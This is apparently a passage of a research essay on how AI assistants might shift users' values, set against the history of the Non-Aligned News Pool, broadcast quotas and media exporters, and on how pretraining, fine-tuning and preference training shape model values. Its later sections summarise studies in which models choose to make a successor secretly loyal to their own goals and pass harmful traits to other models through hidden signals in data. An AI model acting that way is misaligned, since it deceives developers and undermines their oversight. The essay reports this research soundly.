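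Most of the change in opinion fades. The table gives follow-up results on policy views and donations from Hackenburg and colleagues, and on views of social media from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues. In that experiment, participants had to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view.

| What the researchers measured | Effect soon after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | Time between |
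|---|---|---|---|
| Policy views, AI persuader | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |
| Policy views, human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero | 5 to 10 months |
| Donations from a £1 bonus, AI persuader | 21.3 pence | none detectable | about 4.5 months |
| Views of social media, AI persuader | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 standard deviations | 3 weeks |

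The effect shrank by 85% in ten months, but it came from a single conversation of about fifteen minutes. A regular user might be influenced in a similar way every week, which could offset the fading. The weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no such build-up, though participants' exposure was tiny.

There is little evidence of these effects outside experiments so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for real cases to match the laboratory results and found no evidence of them. This is somewhat reassuring about election campaigns, where people watch for manipulation, but less so about advice on marriage or parents, where hardly anyone is looking for it.

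### Underlying values

No experiment described here has shown that an assistant changed a user's underlying values, and none was designed to. A person can change their view on basic income or a British policy without changing how they rank family, faith and independence. Most of the persuasion studies also concern British policies or American voters, so they don't test what happens when a model's defaults are foreign to the user. Agarwal and colleagues tested that, but only for writing.

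Public claims often go further. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, the psychologist Yalda Daryani says that AI is "actively shaping" culture. Daryani and colleagues describe a loop in which people publish text they wrote with AI and developers train the next models on it. The loop is plausible for style, and could narrow the range of what people read. But their paper is an opinion piece based on other researchers' studies of how models answer and how people write with them. It does not follow from those studies that users come to care less about tradition or authority.

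AI assistants might change people's values without exporting new ones. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but an AI that argued for what they already believed did not make them more confident. If the same were true of beliefs about filial duty, an assistant might leave the eldest child less sure of the family's view without making the child more convinced of another. It is unclear whether the same is true, since people may hold such beliefs much more firmly than a view on housing policy.

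The studies of Indian and Brazilian television suggest a way to test whether AI assistants change people's values. If a phone company in Nigeria included a free assistant in its contracts in one region a year before another, researchers could ask World Values Survey questions in both regions beforehand and for several years afterwards. They would also need samples of the assistant's advice, to see whether people's values had moved towards those in the advice or changed in some other way. They could check the survey answers against records of marriages, births and migration. Such a study would have to start soon, because it needs places where few people use an assistant yet.

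## What national news agencies, quotas and home production achieved

Governments that objected to foreign media acted long before anyone had measured its effects. They set up their own news agencies, much as some now build national AI models, and reserved airtime for local programmes and songs. Domestic commercial producers did much more to counter foreign media, often without intending to.

### The Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool

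The Pool, a news exchange with no reporters of its own, began transmitting on 20 January 1975. National agencies sent in items, the Yugoslav agency Tanjug added them to its radio transmissions, and members used whatever they liked. Slaček Brlek's *The Creation of the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool* uses Yugoslav archives to trace the Pool's origins and show that Tanjug had commercial as well as political motives. Swapping copy with other agencies was a cheaper way to cover more of the world than hiring correspondents. Tanjug had already given radio receivers to agencies in Africa, Asia and Latin America, on condition that they used them to receive Tanjug's service and gave a copy to the Yugoslav embassy.

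The first item was a statement by Sri Lanka's prime minister, Sirimavo Bandaranaike. A statement by Yugoslavia's president, Tito, followed the next day, and other leaders' statements followed daily. Editors were unlikely to consider any of this major news.

The Pool's membership grew from 11 agencies at the start to more than 50 by 1980 and 103 by 1992. Its daily traffic rose from 8,000 words in 1975 to 40,000 in 1983 and 120,000 in 1992. Even in 1992, that was fewer than 1,200 words a day per member, about the length of two newspaper articles. In 1983 the Pool carried little more than half as many words as Tanjug alone put out, and roughly one word for every 800 from the four big Western agencies.

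Volume is a crude test, since an editor in Accra may want only one good story from Lusaka. But the evidence on use is no better, and nobody tracked use systematically. Yugoslav embassies reported that newspapers in Ghana and one in Mexico made good use of the items, while editors in Libya and Egypt were reluctant to run them. Yugoslav officials were "not even satisfied with the attitude of our own press". Over the Pool's lifetime, a few countries supplied most of the copy, much of it repeated the official view, and hardly any reached readers in the West.

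The Pool also could not report some of its members' biggest stories. When information ministers met in New Delhi in 1976 to adopt its statute, Sudan's minister accused Libya of attempting a coup, and the Palestinians condemned Syria for invading Lebanon. Any report of such a conflict between members risked a diplomatic incident, and the statute gave the Pool the task of strengthening the movement's unity.

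India's role in the Non-Aligned News Pool did lasting damage to the Pool's reputation among Indian journalists. The Press Trust of India, a national news agency, at first stayed out, so the government sent items to the Pool through its embassy in Belgrade. India then took over as coordinator while it was censoring its own newspapers. After Indira Gandhi lost power in 1977, the new government still tried to persuade the agency to distribute the Pool's service. Jain objected in *The Non-Aligned News Pool. Failure To Grasp Implications* that the Pool's central purpose was to "prettify" dictatorial regimes.

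State funding is too simple a test of a news agency's legitimacy. In many poor countries only the state could pay for an agency, because there were too few newspapers to support one. Slaček Brlek quotes the question of why the BBC was legitimate and Radio Tanzania was not. The obvious answer is that the BBC could broadcast a story that embarrassed its own government, but that concerns editorial independence rather than who pays.

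Time's *Third World vs. Fourth Estate* suggested that the Pool might change the imbalance in world news. The Pool didn't, and it stopped operating in the mid-1990s, after the collapse of Yugoslavia. Its more useful legacy may be technical. Supporters credit it with lower charges for transmitting news, more training for agency journalists, and help for countries that had no news agency.

### Inter Press Service and UNESCO's grants

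Inter Press Service had a better claim to be an alternative supplier. Latin American and European journalists founded it in 1964, and it had its own reporters and did not have to carry ministers' speeches. Mowlana's review for UNESCO puts the agency's output at 100,000 words a day in the early 1980s, more than twice the Pool's, and describes a partner service that distributed its material in the United States. The agency specialised in the stories the reformers wanted about the slow process of development.

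That speciality limited Inter Press Service's market. An editor who took the service for a report on irrigation in Peru still needed Reuters when there was an earthquake, so it supplemented the big agencies but could not replace them. American officials also distrusted it. The Heritage Foundation's *The IPDC*, a hostile account by a conservative research institute, calls the service leftist and cites a State Department complaint about its anti-imperialist line.

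In *Access to the Worldwide Market in News*, Samarajiwa (1982) doubted that any agency based in a poor country could have competed. Samarajiwa, who had edited agency copy in the newsroom of Sri Lanka's public broadcaster, found high start-up and overhead costs, advantages of size, and dumping, which means selling abroad below cost. An agency that has recovered the cost of a report from American newspapers can sell it in Colombo for very little. A newcomer that must recover a correspondent's cost from customers in Colombo can't match that price, even if its report is better.

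Samarajiwa proposed that poor countries bargain with their one strong source of leverage, access for foreign reporters. Western agencies need to send reporters into a country to cover it, and the country could allow this in return for equivalent facilities for Third World agencies. The danger is that a government able to shut out Reuters in a trade dispute could also do so because it disliked a story.

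UNESCO's International Programme for the Development of Communication took the milder course of giving money. The United States proposed the programme and helped fund it, according to the Nautilus Institute (2012), but American support dwindled as the work became more political. The sums were small. The Heritage Foundation lists an early grant of $65,000 for news exchange between a Latin American and an Arab group of agencies, which might have paid for a few correspondents for a year. By the early 2010s, UNESCO put the total since 1980 at roughly $100 million for some 1,500 projects, an average of about $67,000.

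Grants like these could not change the flow of world news, and most of the later ones had other aims. By the end of 2012, at least seventy journalism schools in sixty countries had adapted the programme's model curriculum. A 2012 project in Bhutan started the process that led to the country's first two community radio stations, which opened in 2016. Local stations like these benefit their listeners regardless of how much news Reuters sends.

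Ownership helps explain why some agencies did better than the Pool. According to Mowlana's review for UNESCO, governments wholly owned about 43% of the world's national agencies and part-owned another 27%. The Caribbean News Agency, which took over from a Reuters regional service in 1976, belonged to the private and public newspapers and broadcasters that used it. Because its owners had to print or broadcast what it sent, they had a strong reason to insist on credible copy. Marlene Cuthbert, who studied its early years, considered it a model for the Third World.

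### What local editors chose

The reformers assumed that editors in Lagos or Lima would choose different news if they were free to. UNESCO's *Foreign News in the Media* (1985) tested a version of this assumption. Teams followed the press and broadcasting in 29 countries in 1979, counted the foreign stories and sorted them by place and subject. They also analysed the coverage qualitatively for omissions and tone, and an appendix examined the regional services of the four big Western agencies.

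Local choice clearly affected which places the news covered, but it had much less effect on the kind of story. Media everywhere gave most attention to their own region, so African audiences heard more about Africa than Europeans did. Politics dominated in all regions. Robert Stevenson and Richard Cole, two of the American researchers who contributed to the study, found that bad news featured as much in Third World media as in Western media, and a 1982 study of African newspapers came to the same conclusion. Changing who picked the stories therefore did little to address Narinder Aggarwala's complaint, recorded by Cong, that the mainstream media never bothered with "process-oriented news".

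One partial explanation is that local editors chose from what foreign agencies supplied. Peter Golding and Philip Elliott found in 1977 that three of the big agencies and the film agency Visnews supplied 85% of foreign stories on Nigerian broadcasts. But the small Indiana newspapers described earlier received development stories and left them out. Editors in very different countries seem to have learned the same idea of what news is. Similarly, a study of Canada's national agency found that the agency's choice of stories did more to determine what its customers discussed than the world agencies did, although they supplied most of its foreign copy.

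The 29-country study is better evidence about the subjects of news stories than about the values in them. Mowlana judged it more successful at counting stories than at measuring the images they gave of other countries.

The end of communism provided another test, because newspapers in central and eastern Europe moved from state control to a free market within a few years. Schulz (2001), in *Foreign News in Leading Newspapers of Western and Post-Communist Countries*, compared seven Western and seven post-communist newspapers over two weeks in 1995. Almost all gave more space to the United States than to any other foreign country, though the Estonian, Armenian and Ukrainian papers still covered Russia most. All covered their own region more than any other. Most of the Western papers ran more than twice as many foreign stories per issue as the post-communist ones, which Schulz attributes to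 their higher advertising income. In those two weeks the British *Guardian* mentioned 130 foreign countries and the Estonian paper 56.

Schulz concludes that the political upheaval had little effect on the flow of news. The data only partly support this, because few of the newspapers had also been in the 1979 study, and similarities between East and West in 1995 could themselves be the result of change. The data do support the more modest conclusion that a free press with little money covers less of the world.

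### Quotas and the cultural exception

Editors can ignore a new agency's reports, but a quota removes some of that freedom. The European Community's Television without Frontiers directive of 1989 required member states to ensure, "where practicable", that channels gave most of their airtime, not counting news, sport, games and advertising, to European works.

Channels met the target on average, with a European share of about 61% in 1999 and 64% in 2010, according to the European Commission's monitoring reports. These figures are weak evidence of what the directive achieved, because many public channels had been above half before it existed. In 1983 imports of all kinds filled only about 30% of Western European airtime, although that figure included news and sport. The quota required more change from the commercial channels that opened in the 1980s and filled their first schedules with American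 series. But those channels also had a business reason to change, since viewers tended to prefer local drama once there was money to make it. By the late 1990s the Eurofiction project, a comparison of the five largest European markets, found that domestic fiction was strongest at peak hours and American fiction filled much of the rest of the day.

The directive did less for trade within Europe. Programmes from a broadcaster's own country count as European, and broadcasters mostly met the target with those. A 2018 revision requires streaming services to give at least 30% of their catalogues to European works. A catalogue share is an even poorer guide to viewing than a share of airtime, because subscribers can ignore the European titles.

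Quotas of this kind conflict with free trade in services, and in 1993 a dispute over them nearly held up a world trade agreement. France led the European side, and the result became known as the cultural exception, although the treaty contains no exception for culture. It covers film and television like other services, but a country has to open only the sectors it lists, and the European Community did not list either.

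The New Zealand government elected in 1999 wanted local quotas for television and radio but found that the country had traded away the right to impose them. It settled for a voluntary code with radio stations, and public money went to recording and promoting local songs. New Zealand music rose from about 2% of airplay in the mid-1990s to about 20% in 2005. New Zealand thus achieved a larger change without a legal quota than can be shown for the European directive, perhaps because it paid for songs that stations were willing to play.

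Since 1996, French law has required that 40% of the songs radio stations play at the main listening times be in French. French artists' share of record sales in France rose from about half in the mid-1990s to around 60% in the early 2000s. Stations complied partly by playing a few French hits repeatedly, and in 2016 parliament changed the law to discourage this. The rule protects the French language more than French culture, since it counts French rap over a borrowed American beat but not the English songs of the French duo Daft Punk.

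Sales of local music were also growing in other countries, so the quota can't fully explain the growth in France. Fernando Ferreira and Joel Waldfogel, in *Pop Internationalism* (2010), collected hit charts from 22 countries from 1960 to 2007 and recorded where each artist came from. Listeners' preference for domestic artists grew sharply in the last decade of the data, and national MTV channels and the spread of the internet did not reduce it. If the music trade had displaced local music, the domestic share of the charts should instead have fallen as trade became easier. Countries' shares of the music trade were roughly proportional to the size of their economies, though the American share was smaller than expected for an economy of its size. Ferreira and Waldfogel thought radio quotas might explain part of the rise in local music.

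This is the best evidence against the displacement of local culture, because it covers what people bought and not only what was on offer. But charts list only hits, so a chart from any year would leave out folk musicians who lost their audience in 1965. A singer's nationality is also no guide to a song's language or style. A Swedish band with English lyrics and an American sound counts as local in Stockholm.

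UNESCO's member states voted 148 to 2 in 2005 to adopt a convention that supports quotas and subsidies, with the United States and Israel against. The convention has little practical force. Article 20 leaves a country's duties under other treaties unchanged, so the convention could not have released New Zealand from its trade commitments. China cited it when the United States challenged Chinese restrictions on imported films and publications at the World Trade Organization, but China lost in 2009. The convention's fund for poorer countries depends on voluntary contributions. The convention mainly helps states justify policies they already had, and no study has isolated an effect on what people watch or hear.

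### Who became an exporter

The new exporters of the late twentieth century relied on the same economics as Hollywood. Makers of Latin American telenovelas, nightly serials that run for some months, shoot quickly on a few sets and recover the cost from a large home audience, so they can sell abroad at almost any price. *Los ricos también lloran*, a Mexican serial from 1979, drew an enormous audience in Russia in the early 1990s, when Russian channels had little money and Western programmes cost more.

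India had the largest home audience of all, and Hollywood has seldom taken much more than a tenth of its box office. Indian films also found audiences in places with no Indian population. The anthropologist Brian Larkin asked in 1997 why Hausa speakers in mostly Muslim northern Nigeria had loved them for decades. The films show young people falling in love when their parents have arranged something else, and treat both sides seriously. Viewers told Larkin that these stories resembled their own lives and that American films did not. For them, the useful alternative to Hollywood was also foreign, so a count of local content would not have included it.

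South Korea offers a rough test of whether quotas build an industry. From 1985 its cinemas had to show Korean films on 146 days a year, yet the Korean share of admissions fell to about 16% in 1993 before rising to about half by 2001. In 2006 the government halved the quota to 73 days as it prepared for trade talks with Washington. The share dropped to about 42% in 2008 but was back above half by 2011. The quota alone clearly did not draw audiences to Korean films. Stricter enforcement from 1993 may have helped, but so did new investors and the end of film censorship in 1996, which let directors take on controversial subjects. Television followed a similar course, and after the drama *Winter Sonata* became a craze in Japan in 2003, Korean serials sold across Asia.

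Al Jazeera shows that state money need not ruin a news service. The emir of Qatar financed the channel, which opened in 1996 and hired many journalists from a BBC Arabic television service that had just closed. It put opposition figures and Israeli officials on air, which the region's state broadcasters almost never did. Arab governments complained constantly, which probably did more for its credibility than any statute could have. It has been much gentler with Qatar, but it could report far more news than the Pool because it had to avoid offending only one government instead of about a hundred. Its credibility in the region did not carry over everywhere, and the American channel it opened in 2013 closed in 2016 with a tiny audience.

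### Foreign formats and local owners

Many of the local successes copied foreign models closely. According to Mowlana's review for UNESCO, magazine publishers in Italy, West Germany and the Philippines modelled their magazines on American titles, and some were affiliated with them. The telenovela grew out of Latin American radio serials that American soap manufacturers had sponsored. The publisher Time-Life gave Brazil's Globo money and advisers in the 1960s, although the constitution barred foreign ownership. Al Jazeera's journalists brought the BBC's idea of a news bulletin with them. Critics of cultural imperialism could fairly say that in such cases a local owner had taken over a foreign product.

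But a copied format does not always carry the original's values. The Mexican edition of *Cosmopolitan* was more traditional than the American one, to suit its readers. *Kaun Banega Crorepati*, the licensed Indian version of the British quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, kept the set, the music and the rising prizes, but its host, the film star Amitabh Bachchan, addressed contestants in formal Hindi and drew out their families' stories. The format still celebrates sudden wealth. In news, copying seems to have carried over more of the original's values, because editors adopted a rule for deciding what matters.

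Conversely, a foreign-owned channel can carry local content. When the satellite broadcaster Star reached India in the early 1990s, it offered American serials such as *Santa Barbara* and attracted a small, mostly English-speaking audience. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Star and gradually moved its main channel into Hindi. From 2000 the channel's biggest success was *Kyunki Saas Bhi Kabhi Bahu Thi*, which ran for eight years and whose heroine upheld the duties of a daughter-in-law in a large joint family.

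## How training gives a model its values

A government that wants an assistant with different default values has to decide which stages of training to pay for. Pretraining costs by far the most, so many developers of national models start from a foreign base model and change only the later training. This changes the model's values only if the later training can override what the base model has already learned.

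Researchers can trace a model's values to a stage of training only if they can see or repeat that training, so most of the evidence comes from small open models. The evidence is mostly about political opinions or how an AI should behave, and none of it tests the advice models give about ageing parents.

### Pretraining text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the English training data of three open models and used other language models to classify the documents by political leaning. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, but the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The researchers then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, with the models' answers. The average correlation was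 0.88, and for one model it was above 0.9 before any fine-tuning.

These correlations are weaker evidence of a cause than they appear, because each rests on eight points and the four pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's answers would therefore probably have matched a collection it was not trained on almost as well as its own. The similarity of the collections also suggests that a country that gathers its own English web text will get much the same leanings as everyone else.

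Training text in another language can give a model different leanings, including a government's. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large open training set and found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

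The researchers tested the effect by giving Meta's open model Llama 2 extra pretraining on state-scripted news, then ordinary fine-tuning in English. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but smaller effect. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, which probably made it easier to influence. Still, the experiment supports the United Nations panel's suggestion that a government's position can influence a foreign model even if the government gives the developer no orders.

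Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the most direct experiment on pretraining by changing what the training text said about AI. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Two were trained on ordinary web text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. The researchers then had each model, acting as an AI assistant, choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The artificial documents covered only some of the scenarios, so the researchers could use the others to test whether the effect spread.

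| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text (9% compared with 34%). Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training can correct a fault more easily once the model has a clear representation of it.

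The effect outlasted later training, but the models were small and the researchers trained each one only once. In the test, the models only had to choose between two prepared options, which is much easier than acting well over a long task. The documents concerned an AI's conduct towards its developers. Accounts of assistants helping families share the care of a parent might work in the same way, but nobody has tried this.

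### Fine-tuning examples

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions through the later stages of training. They asked four base models from the Llama and Qwen families 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and repeated the questions at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of two popular sets of examples, both compiled mainly to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat contains real people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains artificial tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability that a small Llama model would answer neutrally by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but made supportive answers 15 percentage points more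 likely. The examples differed in the same way, as 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Two developers with the same base model and no political intentions could therefore produce assistants that answer differently about immigration.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied the share of training examples with each group's answer from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The models exaggerated the mix in their training data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers gave the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time. When the models reasoned before answering, they followed the mix much more closely. On questions that the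 examples did not cover, the models leaned the same way but less strongly.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning matters as much in large commercial models. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers took two pretrained Gemini models and gave them only fine-tuning. On safety tests, these versions scored much like the finished products, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this and warned that it may not hold for other model families.

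### The preference-training formula

For preference training, developers often build a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a human or AI judge would choose. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual version, the difference between the two scores determines the predicted chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 1 corresponds to about 73%.

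Training then pushes the assistant towards answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the old model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. The best trade-off between the two has an exact solution, where *x* is the request, *y* an answer and *r* its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1.

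Suppose a base model recommends the job abroad (answer A) to the eldest child 80% of the time and staying (answer B) 20%, and the reward for B is higher by 1. With β = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.8, while B gets 0.2 × e, or about 0.54. Dividing by their sum, 1.34, gives B a probability of about 0.40. With β = 0.5, B's weight is 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, and its probability rises to about 0.65. With the larger penalty (β = 1), the assistant still recommends the job about 60% of the time, even though 73% of judges would prefer B.

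The result depends heavily on the starting point, as the same calculation shows for other base models.

| Old probability of B | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An answer that the base model almost never gives stays rare, however much most judges like it. In the top row, the model with β = 0.5 gives B more often than judges prefer it, so preference training can also exaggerate a majority opinion. Preference training can't fully explain the exaggeration that Liu and colleagues found, because that exaggeration appeared after fine-tuning alone.

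### What preference training does in practice

If the rewards for two positions are equal, the formula does not change their relative probabilities. This seems to be the usual case. Bhatia and colleagues applied three methods of preference training to their fine-tuned models, using popular sets of answer pairs, and concluded that the models' stances changed little. In most of these pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differ in style, tone or length but take much the same position.

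Their conclusion is slightly too strong. On climate change, two of the three methods raised the probability of a supportive answer by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca did on immigration.

The researchers then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was preferred. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, as one would expect from its formula if the model rarely gave that answer at the start. PPO, an older method that uses a reward model, hardly moved the model in either direction until the researchers lowered β.

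They report that with DPO, a smaller β instead kept the model closer to its starting point. The formula describes only where training would end, and a smaller β also weakens each DPO update, so a short run may stop well before that endpoint.

### Leanings inside the reward model

The formula takes the reward as given, but a reward model has biases of its own. It is itself a language model, which developers have retrained to give scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Gemma ranked "Love" first and one built on Llama ranked "Freedom" first, although the same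 developer had trained both on the same preferences.

The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. The Llama group ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma group did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pretrained base models already differed in this way before anyone turned them into reward models.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical preference data. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially. Even then, both models still differed from Qwen, a Chinese model that leaned further towards relationships than Gemma. Many groups that adapt a model for one country would struggle to collect 100,000 local judgements.

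A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" resembles the eldest child's choice between a career and the family, but the reward models scored single words. The researchers did not use the reward models to train assistants and compare their advice. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so even a large difference between base models need not reflect a difference between countries.

If the scores do affect advice, the base model's leaning enters the formula twice, through the old probabilities and through the reward. In the example above, suppose that judges favour staying by 1, but the reward model favours it by only 0.5 because of its own leaning towards independence. With β = 1, the probability of B then rises from 0.20 to just 0.29.

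### Written principles and instructions

Some developers write a document, called a constitution or model spec, that describes how their assistant should behave. The document has no effect on a model until the developer turns it into training material. Usually, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of the behaviour the document describes.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step before fine-tuning in which the model reads artificial documents that discuss principles and the reasons for them. Two models with identical fine-tuning then adopted different values, depending on which principles they had read about. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together. Principles with explanations also generalised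 better than bare lists of rules. For example, fine-tuning on conversations in which an assistant suggests a carer for a user's parent could teach a model either that parents deserve good care or that the user's plans come first. Documents of this kind could determine which value the model learns.

The developer's hidden instructions need no training, so they are the quickest way to change an assistant's default behaviour and the easiest to get wrong. Waight and colleagues note that xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic.

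How well instructions work depends on a model's earlier training. Liu and colleagues told Democratic-leaning models to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. In one set of runs, this reversed 39% of the Democratic answers from models that had been neutral after their first fine-tuning, but only 14% from models that had leaned Democratic from the start.

### How far the results agree

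These studies, which seem to disagree about whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more, did not all test the same thing. Bhatia and colleagues compared fine-tuning with preference training and deliberately left pretraining out. The Gemini result concerns pretraining and fine-tuning together, so neither study shows that fine-tuning outweighs pretraining.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from what the fine-tuning examples covered. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers on or near the topics Bhatia and colleagues asked about, and the models learned the positions in those answers. The safety examples Tice and colleagues used were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests from users, with little about an AI that deceives its developers, so they did not conflict with the pretraining documents. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning largely determines a model's positions on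 the topics its examples cover, and the base model matters more for other topics.

Ordinary fine-tuning probably includes few examples about duty to ageing parents, so a model's advice to the eldest child may depend a good deal on pretraining. Fine-tuning may still affect that advice, because the models that Liu and colleagues trained also changed their answers to questions that the examples didn't cover.

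Later stages also differ in how well they undo an earlier leaning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned eleven copies of a Llama model to have different leanings, from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, then tried to make each one neutral. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set worked for all eleven. With DPO, a balanced set had little effect, and a strongly partisan copy needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. When the training included GRPO, some copies could not reach neutrality with any mix. GRPO rewards a model's own sampled answers, so a model that almost never gives the other answer has few chances to be rewarded for it.

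### Values in text that other models write

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers that another model, the teacher, has written, because this is much cheaper than paying people to write them. Some of the teacher's values are visible in these answers. For example, the neutral answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which tended not to take sides. The models Bhatia and colleagues trained on them became more neutral too. A developer could find such answers and replace them.

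Values can also pass through text that has nothing to do with them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Harmful tendencies also passed between models, both through numbers and through correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

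The effect appeared only when the teacher and student had the same or closely matched base models. The researchers also proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any material will in general move it in a similar direction. On this evidence, a country with its own base model could train it on a foreign teacher's mathematics answers without also passing on the teacher's preferences.

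Later experiments make that less certain. Tang, Anand and Paulo repeated the number test with small open models, varying what teacher and student had in common, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They counted the runs in which the student's preference for the animal rose above every comparison student's, then measured how much it rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
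|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it makes a very large difference when the text consists only of numbers.

A model's answers to ordinary questions can pass on values as well as information. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices when a business goal conflicted with people's safety. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Student models from other families learned from these answers and later faced business dilemmas of the same kind.

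The two teachers avoided the harmful option in 56% and 25% of cases, a gap of 31 points. The gap was 23 points between students based on IBM's Granite model, so about three quarters of the teachers' difference had passed to a different model family. It was 28 points between students based on an older Qwen model. But when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed. Nobody can yet predict which pairs of models will show a large transfer.

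Models also pass on political leanings this way. Liu and colleagues had partisan Llama models answer general knowledge, common-sense and mathematics questions, then trained three smaller models, two of them from other model families, on the answers. In every combination, the smaller model leaned towards the same side as the model that had produced its training answers.

The signal is hard to remove because a reader can't see it. Tang and Yen found the places where their two teachers would have chosen different next words. These made up only about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training cut the gap by 59% for the Granite students but by only 29% for the Qwen students. Neither having a third model rewrite the answers nor later preference training removed the effect. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties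 Fail* reports a similar problem with Gemini, where removing fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

### Which stages a builder has to control

A builder that wants to change a model's defaults most needs to control the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning can change a model quickly, and a second round can undo an earlier leaning. The examples also have to take positions on questions that matter locally, such as what an eldest child owes the family, because a model will not learn this from polite emails, however many it is trained on. If a foreign model writes the examples, the new model may pick up its defaults, even from answers about chemistry.

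Preference training is worth controlling only if the judges compare answers that differ in values. Local judges who choose between two versions of the same advice will improve its style but won't change the advice the model gives by default. The builder should also test which answers the reward model scores highly before using it, since local judgements may not fully override the leanings of a foreign base model.

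Control over pretraining matters most for questions that the examples don't cover, but a builder may not need to train a model from scratch to get it. Tice and colleagues also tried adding their documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of the base model's training. After fine-tuning and preference training, that model made bad choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, even for these small models, so adding text to an existing base model saves a builder a great deal of computing.

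Changes made on top of a foreign base model may be less durable. Liu and colleagues further fine-tuned their finished models on answers from the opposing party. In the runs with three training stages, this reversed 83% of the Democratic answers from models that had first leaned Republican, but only 28% from models that had leaned Democratic throughout. A ministry that reverses a default should test that default again after a contractor fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

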